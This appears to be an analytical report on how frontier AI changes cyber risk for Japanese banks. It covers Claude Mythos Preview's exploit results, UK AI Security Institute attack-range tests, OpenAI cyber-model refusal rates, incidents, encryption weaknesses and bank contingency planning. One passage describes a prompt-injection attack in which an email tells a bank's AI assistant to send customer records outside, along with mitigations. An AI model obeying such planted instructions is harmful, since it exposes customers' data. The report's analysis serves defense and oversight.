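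Central banks also have a reason to warn early, since the public is more likely to blame them for missing a crisis than for raising a false alarm. In October 2025, the IMF warned that the stock market was more concentrated in a few companies than during the dot-com boom, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). A year later, companies were still increasing their spending on AI. Such warnings, like the red signals on the Bank of Japan's heat map, do little to help predict when a crash will come.

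Market prices offer a partial check on central banks' analyses. The BIS found that by mid-2026 the cost of insuring against default by some AI companies had begun to rise, although share prices still implied large gains. Investors with their own money at stake had thus become somewhat more cautious about AI debt, but they also read central banks' reports, so their caution is not entirely independent.

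### Why the dot-com comparison might fail

Philip Jefferson (2025), vice chair of the Federal Reserve, contrasted the AI boom with the late 1990s in a November 2025 speech. He argued that leading AI companies generally had established and growing earnings, whereas many dot-com companies had little revenue. He also noted that the AI companies had so far made limited use of debt. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, had made a similar point about debt a month earlier, arguing that a crash would hurt shareholders but was less likely to endanger the whole financial system.

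The argument about earnings is still a good one for the hyperscalers, which could survive a failed investment that would have bankrupted a typical dot-com company. Their earnings offer less protection to shareholders. Cisco, which made internet equipment, was highly profitable in 2000, yet its shares lost more than 80% of their value in the crash. The argument doesn't apply to AI developers that still depend on investors' money.

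The argument about debt has weakened considerably since the two economists made it. AI borrowing now makes up almost a third of the bond sales the Fed measures, and it increasingly involves private lenders whose loans are hard to count. A crash today would probably hurt more lenders than one in late 2025 would have, although most would lose money only after shareholders did.

The comparison could also understate the risk. American households have more of their wealth in shares than they did in the late 1990s, according to the BIS, so a crash could make them cut spending more sharply. American companies also make up about 64% of a widely used global share index, which would spread the losses abroad. Governments have more debt than they did then, and inflation is a greater concern, so policymakers may find it harder to support the economy as the Fed did in 2001.

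## Tests and incidents: how AI changes the cyber threat to banks

The Bank of Japan also warned about cyberattacks. A bank's balance sheet shows how much it has lent to funds, but there is no similar record of the undiscovered flaws in its software, so researchers test what AI models can break into and regulators collect reports of real attacks.

### Finding flaws faster

Almost every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read data or take control of a computer. Finding such a flaw and working out how to use it has long required rare skill. Frontier AI models can now do much of this work quickly, even for people who lack that skill. Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first and repair them.

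Attackers may still gain more. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a bank has 1,000 systems, 10 of them with a serious flaw. An attacker with time to examine 20 systems at random has about an 18% chance of finding a flawed one, while an attacker whose AI can examine all 1,000 could find all 10.

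When a software company releases a patch, it also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts customers who haven't installed the patch in more danger than before. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, attribute a large share of real-world harm to flaws that already have a patch. Banks can't always install a patch the day it arrives, because a faulty update can also stop payments.

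The number of patches is rising. Researchers and companies reported about 10 critical flaws a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day in the seven weeks after April 1, 2026, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. They caution that these counts also grow with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. In May the FSA told financial firms to prepare for a burst of newly found flaws and patches. By September, Toyo Keizai's *銀行システム｢停止前夜｣* (2026) was describing an "abnormal situation" (異常事態) among the banks' security teams.

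### Claude Mythos Preview

Much of the alarm began on April 7, 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organizations so that they could repair their software before others had similar models. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners.

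*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how well Mythos Preview and Anthropic's previous best model could turn flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working attacks. A newer version of Firefox had already fixed the flaws. The older model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

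The researchers also found that the model reduced the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. Money was not much of an obstacle either, since the search that found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems cost under $20,000.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its models as powerful, and outsiders could not check most of these findings at the time. Over 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Their review is useful evidence, but it was not independent because Anthropic hired them.

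Financial authorities had particular reason to worry because many banks use the same operating systems and suppliers, so one new flaw could expose dozens of banks at once. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) warn that AI is helping people find a wider range of flaws, and find them faster. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the attackers' abilities were now on another level, according to 第一ライフ資産運用経済研究所, a research institute of the insurer Dai-ichi Life. The Next Web's *OpenAI gives Japan’s megabanks its newest model for cyber defence* (2026) reported that by late May she had announced that Japan's three largest banks would get a cybersecurity model from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

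### The British government's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview independently. In one set of tasks, a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

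Aldasoro and colleagues, also using the institute's results, report 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a few weeks later. These differences are too small to rank the two models. A second company caught up within weeks, which matters more because keeping one model from the public then gives defenders little extra time.

The institute's harder tests simulate whole networks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported the results of a second round in May, which used a newer version of the model.

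| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. A model with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65% could plausibly succeed in three of them. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that one full attempt with Mythos Preview costs $5,000 to $10,000. At three successes in ten, each success would cost about $17,000 to $33,000, which is still low for a criminal group.

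The institute also estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Starting from one-hour tasks, models would reach 8-hour tasks in two years at the slower pace and 34-hour tasks at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend, though two models are too few to tell whether that pace will last.

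On September 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own ratings, according to DWealth News' *Has a ‘Superhacker’ Been Unleashed?* A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a human directing each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later with additional safeguards.

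### What the 95% figure measures

On November 16, 2026, Toyo Keizai published *AIは｢システムの裏口｣を狙う*, an article on cybersecurity advice from the Bank of Japan and OpenAI. According to its headline, an AI for testing attacks completed "95% of tasks" (課題の95%). A reader could easily conclude that AI can break into 95% of the systems it attacks.

The figure almost certainly comes from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), but there it measures how often OpenAI's models, in tests, complied with requests for help with advanced hacking instead of refusing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also describes it as the share of requests the model responded to.

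| Model | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, version for approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber is based on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the gap between 1.5% and 95% comes from how often the models refuse requests. OpenAI trained the Cyber version to do better at some specialized tasks, but it did worse than Sol in a test of finding and reporting flaws.

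The 1.5% may be the more important number for banks, because it suggests that a criminal with an ordinary account would get little help with such requests. That protection fails if the criminal takes over an approved defender's account or uses another developer's model that refuses less. OpenAI's work on real software is better evidence of what GPT-5.6-Cyber can do. In that work, the model found over 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system.

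### An empty building with the alarm switched off

The networks in the AI Security Institute's April tests had no staff watching for intruders and none of the usual defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real bank, a failed attempt could lead the security team to block the attacker's access, so an attacker can't count on ten independent tries. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

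Banks also have systems that the tests did not imitate. Many keep their accounts on decades-old software that outsiders have never seen, and a thief would need to learn how the bank approves payments. This obscurity offers only partial protection, because Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could also attack programs whose source code is not public, and bank staff also use ordinary browsers and operating systems.

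In other ways, the tests may underestimate the danger. The institute limited how much computing power each attempt could use, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the limit. Developers have since released more capable models.

In August 2026, the Japanese broadcaster TBS showed an attack on an imaginary bank. Experts from a security company told an AI to halt the bank's business and gave it no further instructions. The AI started from a branch computer, found a route to the head office and locked a computer there within minutes. The demonstration shows how little direction such an AI needs, but it is weak evidence about real banks because its makers also decided how well the imaginary bank would defend itself.

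### Attacks on Japanese financial firms

The best Japanese record of incidents is the FSA's *金融分野におけるITレジリエンスに関する分析レポート* (2026), an annual review of computer failures in finance. Banks, insurers, brokers and other financial firms reported about 1,600 failures between April 2025 and March 2026. Of the roughly 1,500 that firms had classified, about 120 (8.2%) involved break-ins or denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until customers can't use it. Software faults and human or management errors caused almost 70%.

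These percentages count incidents and ignore how serious they were. A website that is slow for an hour counts once, and so does the theft of a million customers' data. The FSA describes several of the worst attacks without naming the firms:

- Intruders broke into a financial firm's contractor through a flaw in its network equipment. They encrypted some of its files, a method known as ransomware, and stole personal information.
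- An outsider was able to see customer data in a financial firm's own system for several days, and may have copied it.
- Callers posing as bank staff led customers to fake websites, stole their online banking passwords and transferred their money.

In June 2025 the insurer Sompo Japan disclosed one of the largest data breaches that a Japanese financial firm has reported. It said that an outsider had had access to its systems for several days in April and that up to about 17.5 million records might have leaked. It had found no sign of misuse.

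Other criminals stole money directly. In the first half of 2025, they used stolen passwords to make more than ¥500 billion of trades in other people's accounts at Japanese brokers, often to push up the price of shares they already owned. The total includes both purchases and sales, so customers lost much less. Theft from companies' online bank accounts rose from about ¥270 million in 2024 to ¥3.1 billion in 2025, according to the security company トレンドマイクロ (Trend Micro).

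These losses are serious for the victims but small for the financial system. Japan's largest banks could cover ¥3.1 billion from a day or two of ordinary profit. An incident that stopped a large bank from making payments would threaten financial stability, but none of these did.

### Did the attackers use AI?

Nobody has shown publicly that AI was behind the Japanese incidents above. In its account of the year's main incidents, the FSA mentions AI only in connection with the phone scams. It lists better fake voices as part of the background but doesn't claim that any particular caller used one. The intruders at the contractor used a flaw in network equipment, a method criminals used long before they had AI.

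Trend Micro found traces of AI in other attacks in 2025, including fake websites, mass-produced emails and false job interviews. This shows that criminals use AI, but not that AI caused the elevenfold rise in theft from companies. Criminals had also started to target companies with phone scams previously aimed mostly at individuals.

Victims of a cyberattack usually can't see which tools the attackers used. An email in perfect Japanese, for example, could come from an AI model or a Japanese speaker. The model's developer sometimes knows more. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, including financial institutions, and had broken into a few. Anthropic could establish this because it had records of what the hackers asked Claude to do. No developer would have had such records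 if the hackers had run a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

An even bigger limitation is that the FSA's year ended on March 31, 2026, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its figures can't reflect the newest models' effects. The Daiwa Institute of Research, a Japanese think tank, wrote in November in *AIによるサイバー攻撃の嵐* (2026) that the deterioration in cybersecurity had intensified since April. This expert assessment of the overall trend can't replace a count of attacks on banks.

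### From possible to probable

The chance that an attack stops a large bank depends on how many capable groups try, how often they get in, and how often a break-in spreads far enough to halt payments. The British tests help estimate how often attackers get in, but only for weakly defended networks. They can't measure how many groups want to stop a Japanese bank or how well its staff would contain a break-in.

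A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose three large banks each go ten years without an attack that halts their operations. Even if the true risk were 10% per bank per year, they would have about a 4% chance of such a record by luck alone. We therefore can't easily tell a very small risk from a worrying one by looking at the past, even if attackers' abilities stay the same, and AI has clearly changed those abilities.

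Both kinds of evidence still help banks decide what to do first. The incidents suggest that banks should pay close attention to their contractors and to stolen passwords, since real attackers have used both. The tests suggest that banks have less time than before to repair known flaws. According to Bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026), Anthropic executive Michael Sellitto urged governments and banks in October to act within 12 months, while restricted access to the strongest models still gave defenders some advantage. He did not predict a major attack after that period.

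### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption keeps bank messages secret and lets a bank check who sent them. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. If someone finds an easier way to solve one, every product that relies on that problem becomes weaker, however well it was programmed.

On December 5, 2026, six weeks after the Bank of Japan's report, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses of this kind while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said the weaknesses affect "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) read the statement as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse.

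The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. A US government institute chose these newer methods because future quantum computers may be able to break the older ones. Banks had expected to have years to switch. In 2024, an FSA study group suggested the mid-2030s as a rough target for Japanese banks' most important systems. The December announcement gives banks a reason to switch sooner, regardless of when anyone builds a powerful quantum computer.

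Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, but the companies' willingness to pay for a faster switch suggests that the problem is more than theoretical. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that both plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027 instead of "several years out". Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had already backed a US government call for a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Their support matters to banks that rent computing from them.

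A bank that doesn't know the names of the algorithms can't repair only the affected systems. It has to find out where it uses older encryption, including in cash machines, phone apps and suppliers' products. It also can't switch to a new encryption method alone, because two banks that exchange payment messages must both support it.

Data that must stay secret for a long time is the most urgent to protect. Suppose a bank finishes switching in 2031 and its customer records must stay private for ten years. Records it sends with the old encryption just before the switch need protection until 2041. An attacker could copy them as they are sent and wait for a way to read them.

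But changing systems too quickly is also risky. According to the FSA, an upgrade to a new message format for foreign transfers left some payments stuck in the year to March 2026, because the people involved had misunderstood the specifications and had not tested the change thoroughly enough. New encryption will require changes to many more systems.

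## Surveys of banks and plans for an attack

Judging by 春夏冬's account, none of the scenarios in the Bank of Japan's stress test includes a cyberattack, so the test can't show how banks would cope with one. The evidence on banks' readiness comes from surveys, banks' and officials' plans, and past computer failures.

### From a stopped payment to a loss of confidence

If an attack stopped a large bank's computers on a weekday morning, its customers couldn't transfer money or use its cash machines, and companies that bank there couldn't pay wages or suppliers.

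Other banks notice by the afternoon. Bank A owes Bank B ¥300 billion that day, and Bank B owes Bank C ¥250 billion. Bank B has only ¥100 billion in its account at the Bank of Japan, so without Bank A's money it is ¥150 billion short. Bank C may then go unpaid too, even though Bank B's own computers are working.

At this stage nobody has lost much money, and Bank B can borrow the ¥150 billion from the Bank of Japan if it has enough government bonds to pledge. But a central bank can't repair Bank A's computers. If the attackers have altered Bank A's records, it may not know how much it owes. Other banks may stop lending to it, and depositors may wonder which bank is next.

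Japan has already experienced the first part of this sequence, though an attack didn't cause it. In October 2023, the Zengin system, which carries transfers between almost all Japanese banks, failed for ten banks after an equipment change. The failure disrupted about five million transfers over two days, but depositors did not rush to withdraw their money. This is good evidence that a short payment failure doesn't cause a panic by itself. An attack could be more frightening because customers wouldn't know whether the attackers still had access after the bank reopened.

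### One supplier, many banks

The ten banks' systems failed at the same time because they had all just switched to the same new equipment. The FSA expects this kind of risk to grow. Its *Analytical Report on IT Resilience in the Financial Sector* (2026) warns that financial institutions are relying more heavily on outside companies for their software and computing.

Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If they use separate systems and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. If they all use one supplier with a 1% chance of failing, each bank's risk is still 1%, but the chance that all ten stop at once rises to 1%.

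Sharing computer systems also has security advantages. Most shinkin banks use a common computer center, which can hire security specialists that a small lender could not afford and can fix a flaw once for all the banks it serves. A bank that left to run its own system might well be easier to attack.

AI gives banks another shared supplier. In a global survey between October 2025 and January 2026, 69% of all respondents, and 76% of those in the financial industry, relied on OpenAI, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). The percentages do not measure how much work would stop during an OpenAI outage. A bank could manage for a week without OpenAI's document summaries, but it would be less safe within minutes if it used OpenAI to watch for intruders.

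### Withdrawals by phone

The Bank of Japan warned in October that mobile services have made deposits easier to move, which could speed up withdrawals after an attack. For example, suppose 5% of customers want to leave a hypothetical bank with one million customers and ¥3 trillion of deposits. The bank would lose ¥25 billion on the first day if each of them withdrew a daily limit of ¥500,000 from a cash machine, but ¥150 billion if each transferred an average balance of ¥3 million by phone.

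Real withdrawals can be far faster than that. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, its depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in a single day.

Most Japanese households have less reason to rush to withdraw their money than that bank's customers did, because deposit insurance covers ordinary savings of up to ¥10 million per person at each bank, plus interest. But the insurance is meant for bank failures and doesn't help a customer who has to pay the rent while the bank's computers are down. An attack that stops a bank's app also stops withdrawals through it, so the largest outflow might come when the service returns, or at other banks that use the same supplier and are still open.

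### What 150 institutions told the Bank

In August 2026, the Bank published a survey of how 150 financial institutions use generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, and how they manage its risks. Around 80% already used it, and more than 90% were using or testing it, according to Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI*. Most found it usable but in need of improvement in all areas.

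Financial institutions have adopted generative AI quickly. In the Bank's first survey of this kind, in 2024, about 30% used it and about 60% were either using or testing it. They used it mainly for office work such as summarizing, correcting and translating documents.

In the 80% figure, a bank where a few employees summarize meetings with AI counts the same as one that uses it in every branch. The figure also can't be applied to all Japanese lenders, because the survey covered 150 institutions and Japan has almost 500 regional banks and cooperative lenders. Many small lenders buy AI as part of a supplier's product, so they depend on the supplier for safeguards that a megabank (one of the three largest banks) could build for itself.

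Wider use of AI can also give attackers new ways into a bank's systems. If a bank's AI assistant reads incoming email and can look up customer records, an attacker could email it a hidden instruction to send some of those records to an outside address. The bank can reduce this danger by limiting which records the assistant can open and requiring an employee to approve anything it sends.

A survey can record whether a bank has such rules, but not whether its employees follow them. A bank that tests its rules every month and one that wrote them two years ago and forgot them could both truthfully answer "yes". High adoption is therefore not evidence of how well banks are protected.

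### The council and its working group

Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama called together a public-private council on April 24, 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Bank of Japan Governor Kazuo Ueda attended, along with the heads of the megabanks and of Japan Exchange Group, which owns the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Katayama said the threat had already arrived, according to the FSA. She wanted banks to patch flaws sooner after learning of them and to prepare better for incidents.

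The council approved a working group, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos*. Okasaka reported for Reuters that the group has 36 member organizations, including megabanks, internet banks, the Bank of Japan and the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI. Mizuho Financial Group's chief information security officer chairs the group, which first met on May 14. According to the FSA's notice, *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures”* (2026), its purpose is to discuss the threats and joint responses at a practical level.

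The mix of members is useful because AI developers know what their models can do, suppliers know which software many banks share, and banks know which services they most need to keep running. But hundreds of lenders are not members, and some members have an interest in the outcome because Anthropic and OpenAI sell the kind of AI that banks might buy for their defense.

The FSA and the Bank of Japan jointly made the May 22 request to financial firms. 柏村 (2026) argues in *金融機関は AI 攻撃を AI で防げるのか* that banks should not expect to block every AI-assisted attack, and that the financial system has to be able to keep working through one. He recommends that institutions identify their most important services, patch the most dangerous flaws first, check their contracts with suppliers and plan how to keep operating. In its July report, the FSA similarly told institutions to assume that some incidents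 will happen despite their precautions.

### Frontier AI as a defense

The megabanks are also turning to frontier AI to protect themselves. Besides the OpenAI model they expected in May, they were trying to get Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's 3 Megabanks to Gain Access to OpenAI's New AI Model* (2026). *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reports that the government and major institutions secured access to Mythos, and that Katayama announced in June that the megabanks could use advanced AI tools from companies including Google.

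After a bank finds a flaw, a specialist has to confirm that it is real, a programmer or supplier has to write a patch, and the bank has to test and install it. Suppose AI raises the number of real flaws a bank finds from 20 a month to 200, but the bank's staff can test and install only 50 patches a month. The backlog then grows by 150 a month. The bank is still better off knowing about the flaws, because it can repair the worst ones first, but its list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to a criminal.

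Banks can also limit the damage from a break-in. Amari describes a shift toward "zero-trust" security, in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the bank. An intruder who takes over a branch computer then can't easily get into the head office's systems.

Access to the best models depends partly on decisions in the United States. In mid-June, a Reuters story carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026), reported that the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models on national security grounds. A Japanese bank that relies on an American model therefore needs a way to defend itself if it loses access at short notice.

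Some cybersecurity specialists thought in June that the alarm about Mythos was overblown, and that access to such a model would not immediately let criminals carry out attacks they were previously incapable of. If they are right, banks have more time to prepare, though faster patching would still be useful. But the specialists were judging the models available in June, and OpenAI released a more capable one in September.

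### Stopping a service to protect it

At a June press briefing, Masahiko Kato, who chairs the Japanese Bankers Association (JBA), the banks' lobby group, said cash machines and similar services "could be proactively suspended in order to protect customers' assets", Tuoi Tre News reported. Online banking might also have to stop. In a September interview with Toyo Keizai, the chair of the public-private working group described a temporary halt as the last resort for protecting customers. Kato is president of Mizuho Bank, and the working group's chair also comes from Mizuho, so their statements are weaker evidence of a shared plan than statements from two different banks would be.

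Halting a service can limit an attack because intruders need a running system to move stolen money or reach more computers. It also gives the bank time to install a patch. But customers who can't pay their bills face the same disruption whether an attacker or the bank stopped the service.

Suppose a one-day halt would cost a bank ¥2 billion and a successful attack would cost it ¥100 billion. If the halt would reliably prevent the attack, the bank gains on average by halting whenever it estimates the chance of a successful attack at more than 2%. At a chance just above 2%, about 49 of every 50 halts would turn out to be unnecessary. A halt also costs customers and other companies money. If they would lose ¥8 billion, the total cost is ¥10 billion and the threshold rises to 10%, although it would be lower if the attack would hurt them too.

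No bank can estimate that chance precisely during an attack. Its managers may also be judged unfairly afterwards, because people notice an unnecessary halt but can't see an attack that a halt prevented. Managers could therefore wait too long. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption could also stage a convincing break-in so that a cautious bank shuts itself down.

Mizuho's past shutdowns show how much notice matters. Between June 2018 and July 2019, the bank closed its cash machines and online banking nine times to move to a new computer system. It announced the dates in advance, so customers could take out cash or pay bills early. On February 28, 2021, more than 4,000 of its cash machines failed without warning and kept over 5,000 cards and passbooks. The FSA later ordered the bank to improve how it managed its systems. In an attack, the bank could choose when to shut down its services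 and prevent the machines from keeping cards, but it could not give customers days of notice.

A bank could stop only some of its services. For example, it could block transfers to new recipients while letting wages and rent go through, or close online banking but keep cash machines running. To do this, it needs systems it can separate quickly, and it has to know which ones the intruder has reached.

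Scammers could also exploit a halt, because an email asking customers to "reactivate" their accounts is more believable when the real service is down. On November 6, after a series of break-ins and data leaks, the FSA warned that criminals might use leaked information to write more convincing fake emails. It asked bank customers not to click email links carelessly, not to reuse passwords, and to report unfamiliar transactions to their bank quickly. It also recommended login methods that protect an account even if the customer is tricked into visiting a fake website.

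### Digital money

In a speech at an IMF seminar in Tokyo in late November, Kazushige Kamiyama of the Bank of Japan discussed new kinds of money and tokenization, which turns assets such as bonds and deposits into digital tokens that people can trade on programmable platforms. He saw benefits in connecting institutions and markets this way but warned that it could amplify market movements in times of stress, according to The News International's *Bank of Japan calls on policy makers to create ‘anchor of trust’* (2026). The newspaper also linked his call for stronger safeguards to growing cyber risks.

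Tokenization could make it harder to decide whether to halt a service. Suppose a platform automatically sells a borrower's bond tokens whenever their value falls below a set level. If an attacker feeds the platform a false price overnight, it could sell thousands of tokens before bank staff can respond. Stopping the platform would prevent more of these sales, but it would also block every legitimate payment that depends on it.

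Kamiyama argued that central bank money should remain the "anchor of trust". People accept a bank's digital money more readily if they are sure they can exchange it for money issued by the central bank. He also thinks the benefits of tokenization depend on sound institutions, clear laws and cooperation between the public and private sectors. These principles for designing a payment system offer little evidence about how well today's banks would handle an attack.

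### Requests, advice and orders

Few of the recent measures legally bind a bank. Amari calls the May 22 document a "directive", but the FSA titled it a request.

| Measure | What it requires of banks |
|---|---|
| FSA's AI discussion paper, March 2026 | Nothing. It sets out preliminary views for discussion |
| Public-private working group, from May 2026 | Nothing by law. Members cooperate voluntarily |
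| Joint request by the FSA and the Bank of Japan, May 2026 | No new legal duty, though supervisors can ask what a bank has done |
| Financial Stability Board's sound practices, October 2026 | Nothing directly. National authorities decide whether to use them |
| FSA order to a bank to improve its business | The bank must comply |

Most banks still have good reason to follow a request from the FSA, because ignoring it can lead to an inspection and an order.

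The discussion paper is much more tentative. In *Publication of AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)* (2026), the FSA says new technology may significantly change the problems it has identified, and invites comments. A detailed rule written in March, before Mythos, might already be out of date.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body, has also chosen advice over rules. On October 16, a week before its own Financial System Report, the Bank of Japan announced the FSB's final report on sound practices for responsible AI adoption.

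In its comments on the FSB's work, the JBA broadly agreed with the FSB's account of AI's benefits, including better fraud detection, and its risks, including cyberattacks and dependence on third parties. The association said it was not asking for uniform binding requirements or very detailed supervision, and it wanted more recognition that failing to use AI carries risks of its own. That is a reasonable point about defense, since a bank without AI may find its flaws later than its attackers do, but an association of banks also has an interest in lighter rules.

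Flexible advice suits institutions ranging from MUFG to a local cooperative lender, but its weakness is that one careless bank can put others at risk. If 29 of 30 banks on a shared network follow the advice, an attacker can still try to get in through the thirtieth.

### What only a drill can find

Plans often depend on estimates that nobody has checked. Suppose a bank plans to restore its accounts from a backup within 4 hours. During a drill, its staff find that they have 400 terabytes to copy and that the equipment copies 10 terabytes an hour, so the work would take 40 hours. A survey taken the day before would have recorded that the bank had a recovery plan, but not that its estimate was wrong.

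Banks use several kinds of drill to test different parts of their defenses. In a discussion exercise, managers talk through an imaginary attack and can discover, for example, that two departments each expect the other to call the regulator. In a threat-led penetration test, hired specialists imitate criminals and try to break into the bank's working systems, usually without warning most of its staff. A recovery drill tests whether the bank can rebuild its systems after an attack. The FSA has run Delta Wall, an exercise for the whole financial industry, every year since 2016. The FSA's July report also covers exercises on failures of the cloud computing services that banks rent from outside companies.

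Even a demanding drill is easier to handle than a real attack. The organizers choose a scenario they can imagine and a date when the right people are available, and they avoid harming real customers. A real attacker might strike during a holiday, use an unknown flaw and hit several banks at once. A failed drill is therefore strong evidence of a problem the bank needs to fix, but a bank that passes has only modest evidence that it is safe.

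In January 2026, Regulation Asia reported that the Bank of Japan had found Japanese institutions moving toward plans that cover all kinds of emergency, but with gaps remaining in their management of third-party risk and in executives' participation in drills. Technical staff can practice restoring a database without their executives, but an executive would probably have to decide whether to close a bank's cash machines to millions of customers. An executive who has skipped the drills would be making that decision for the first time during an attack.
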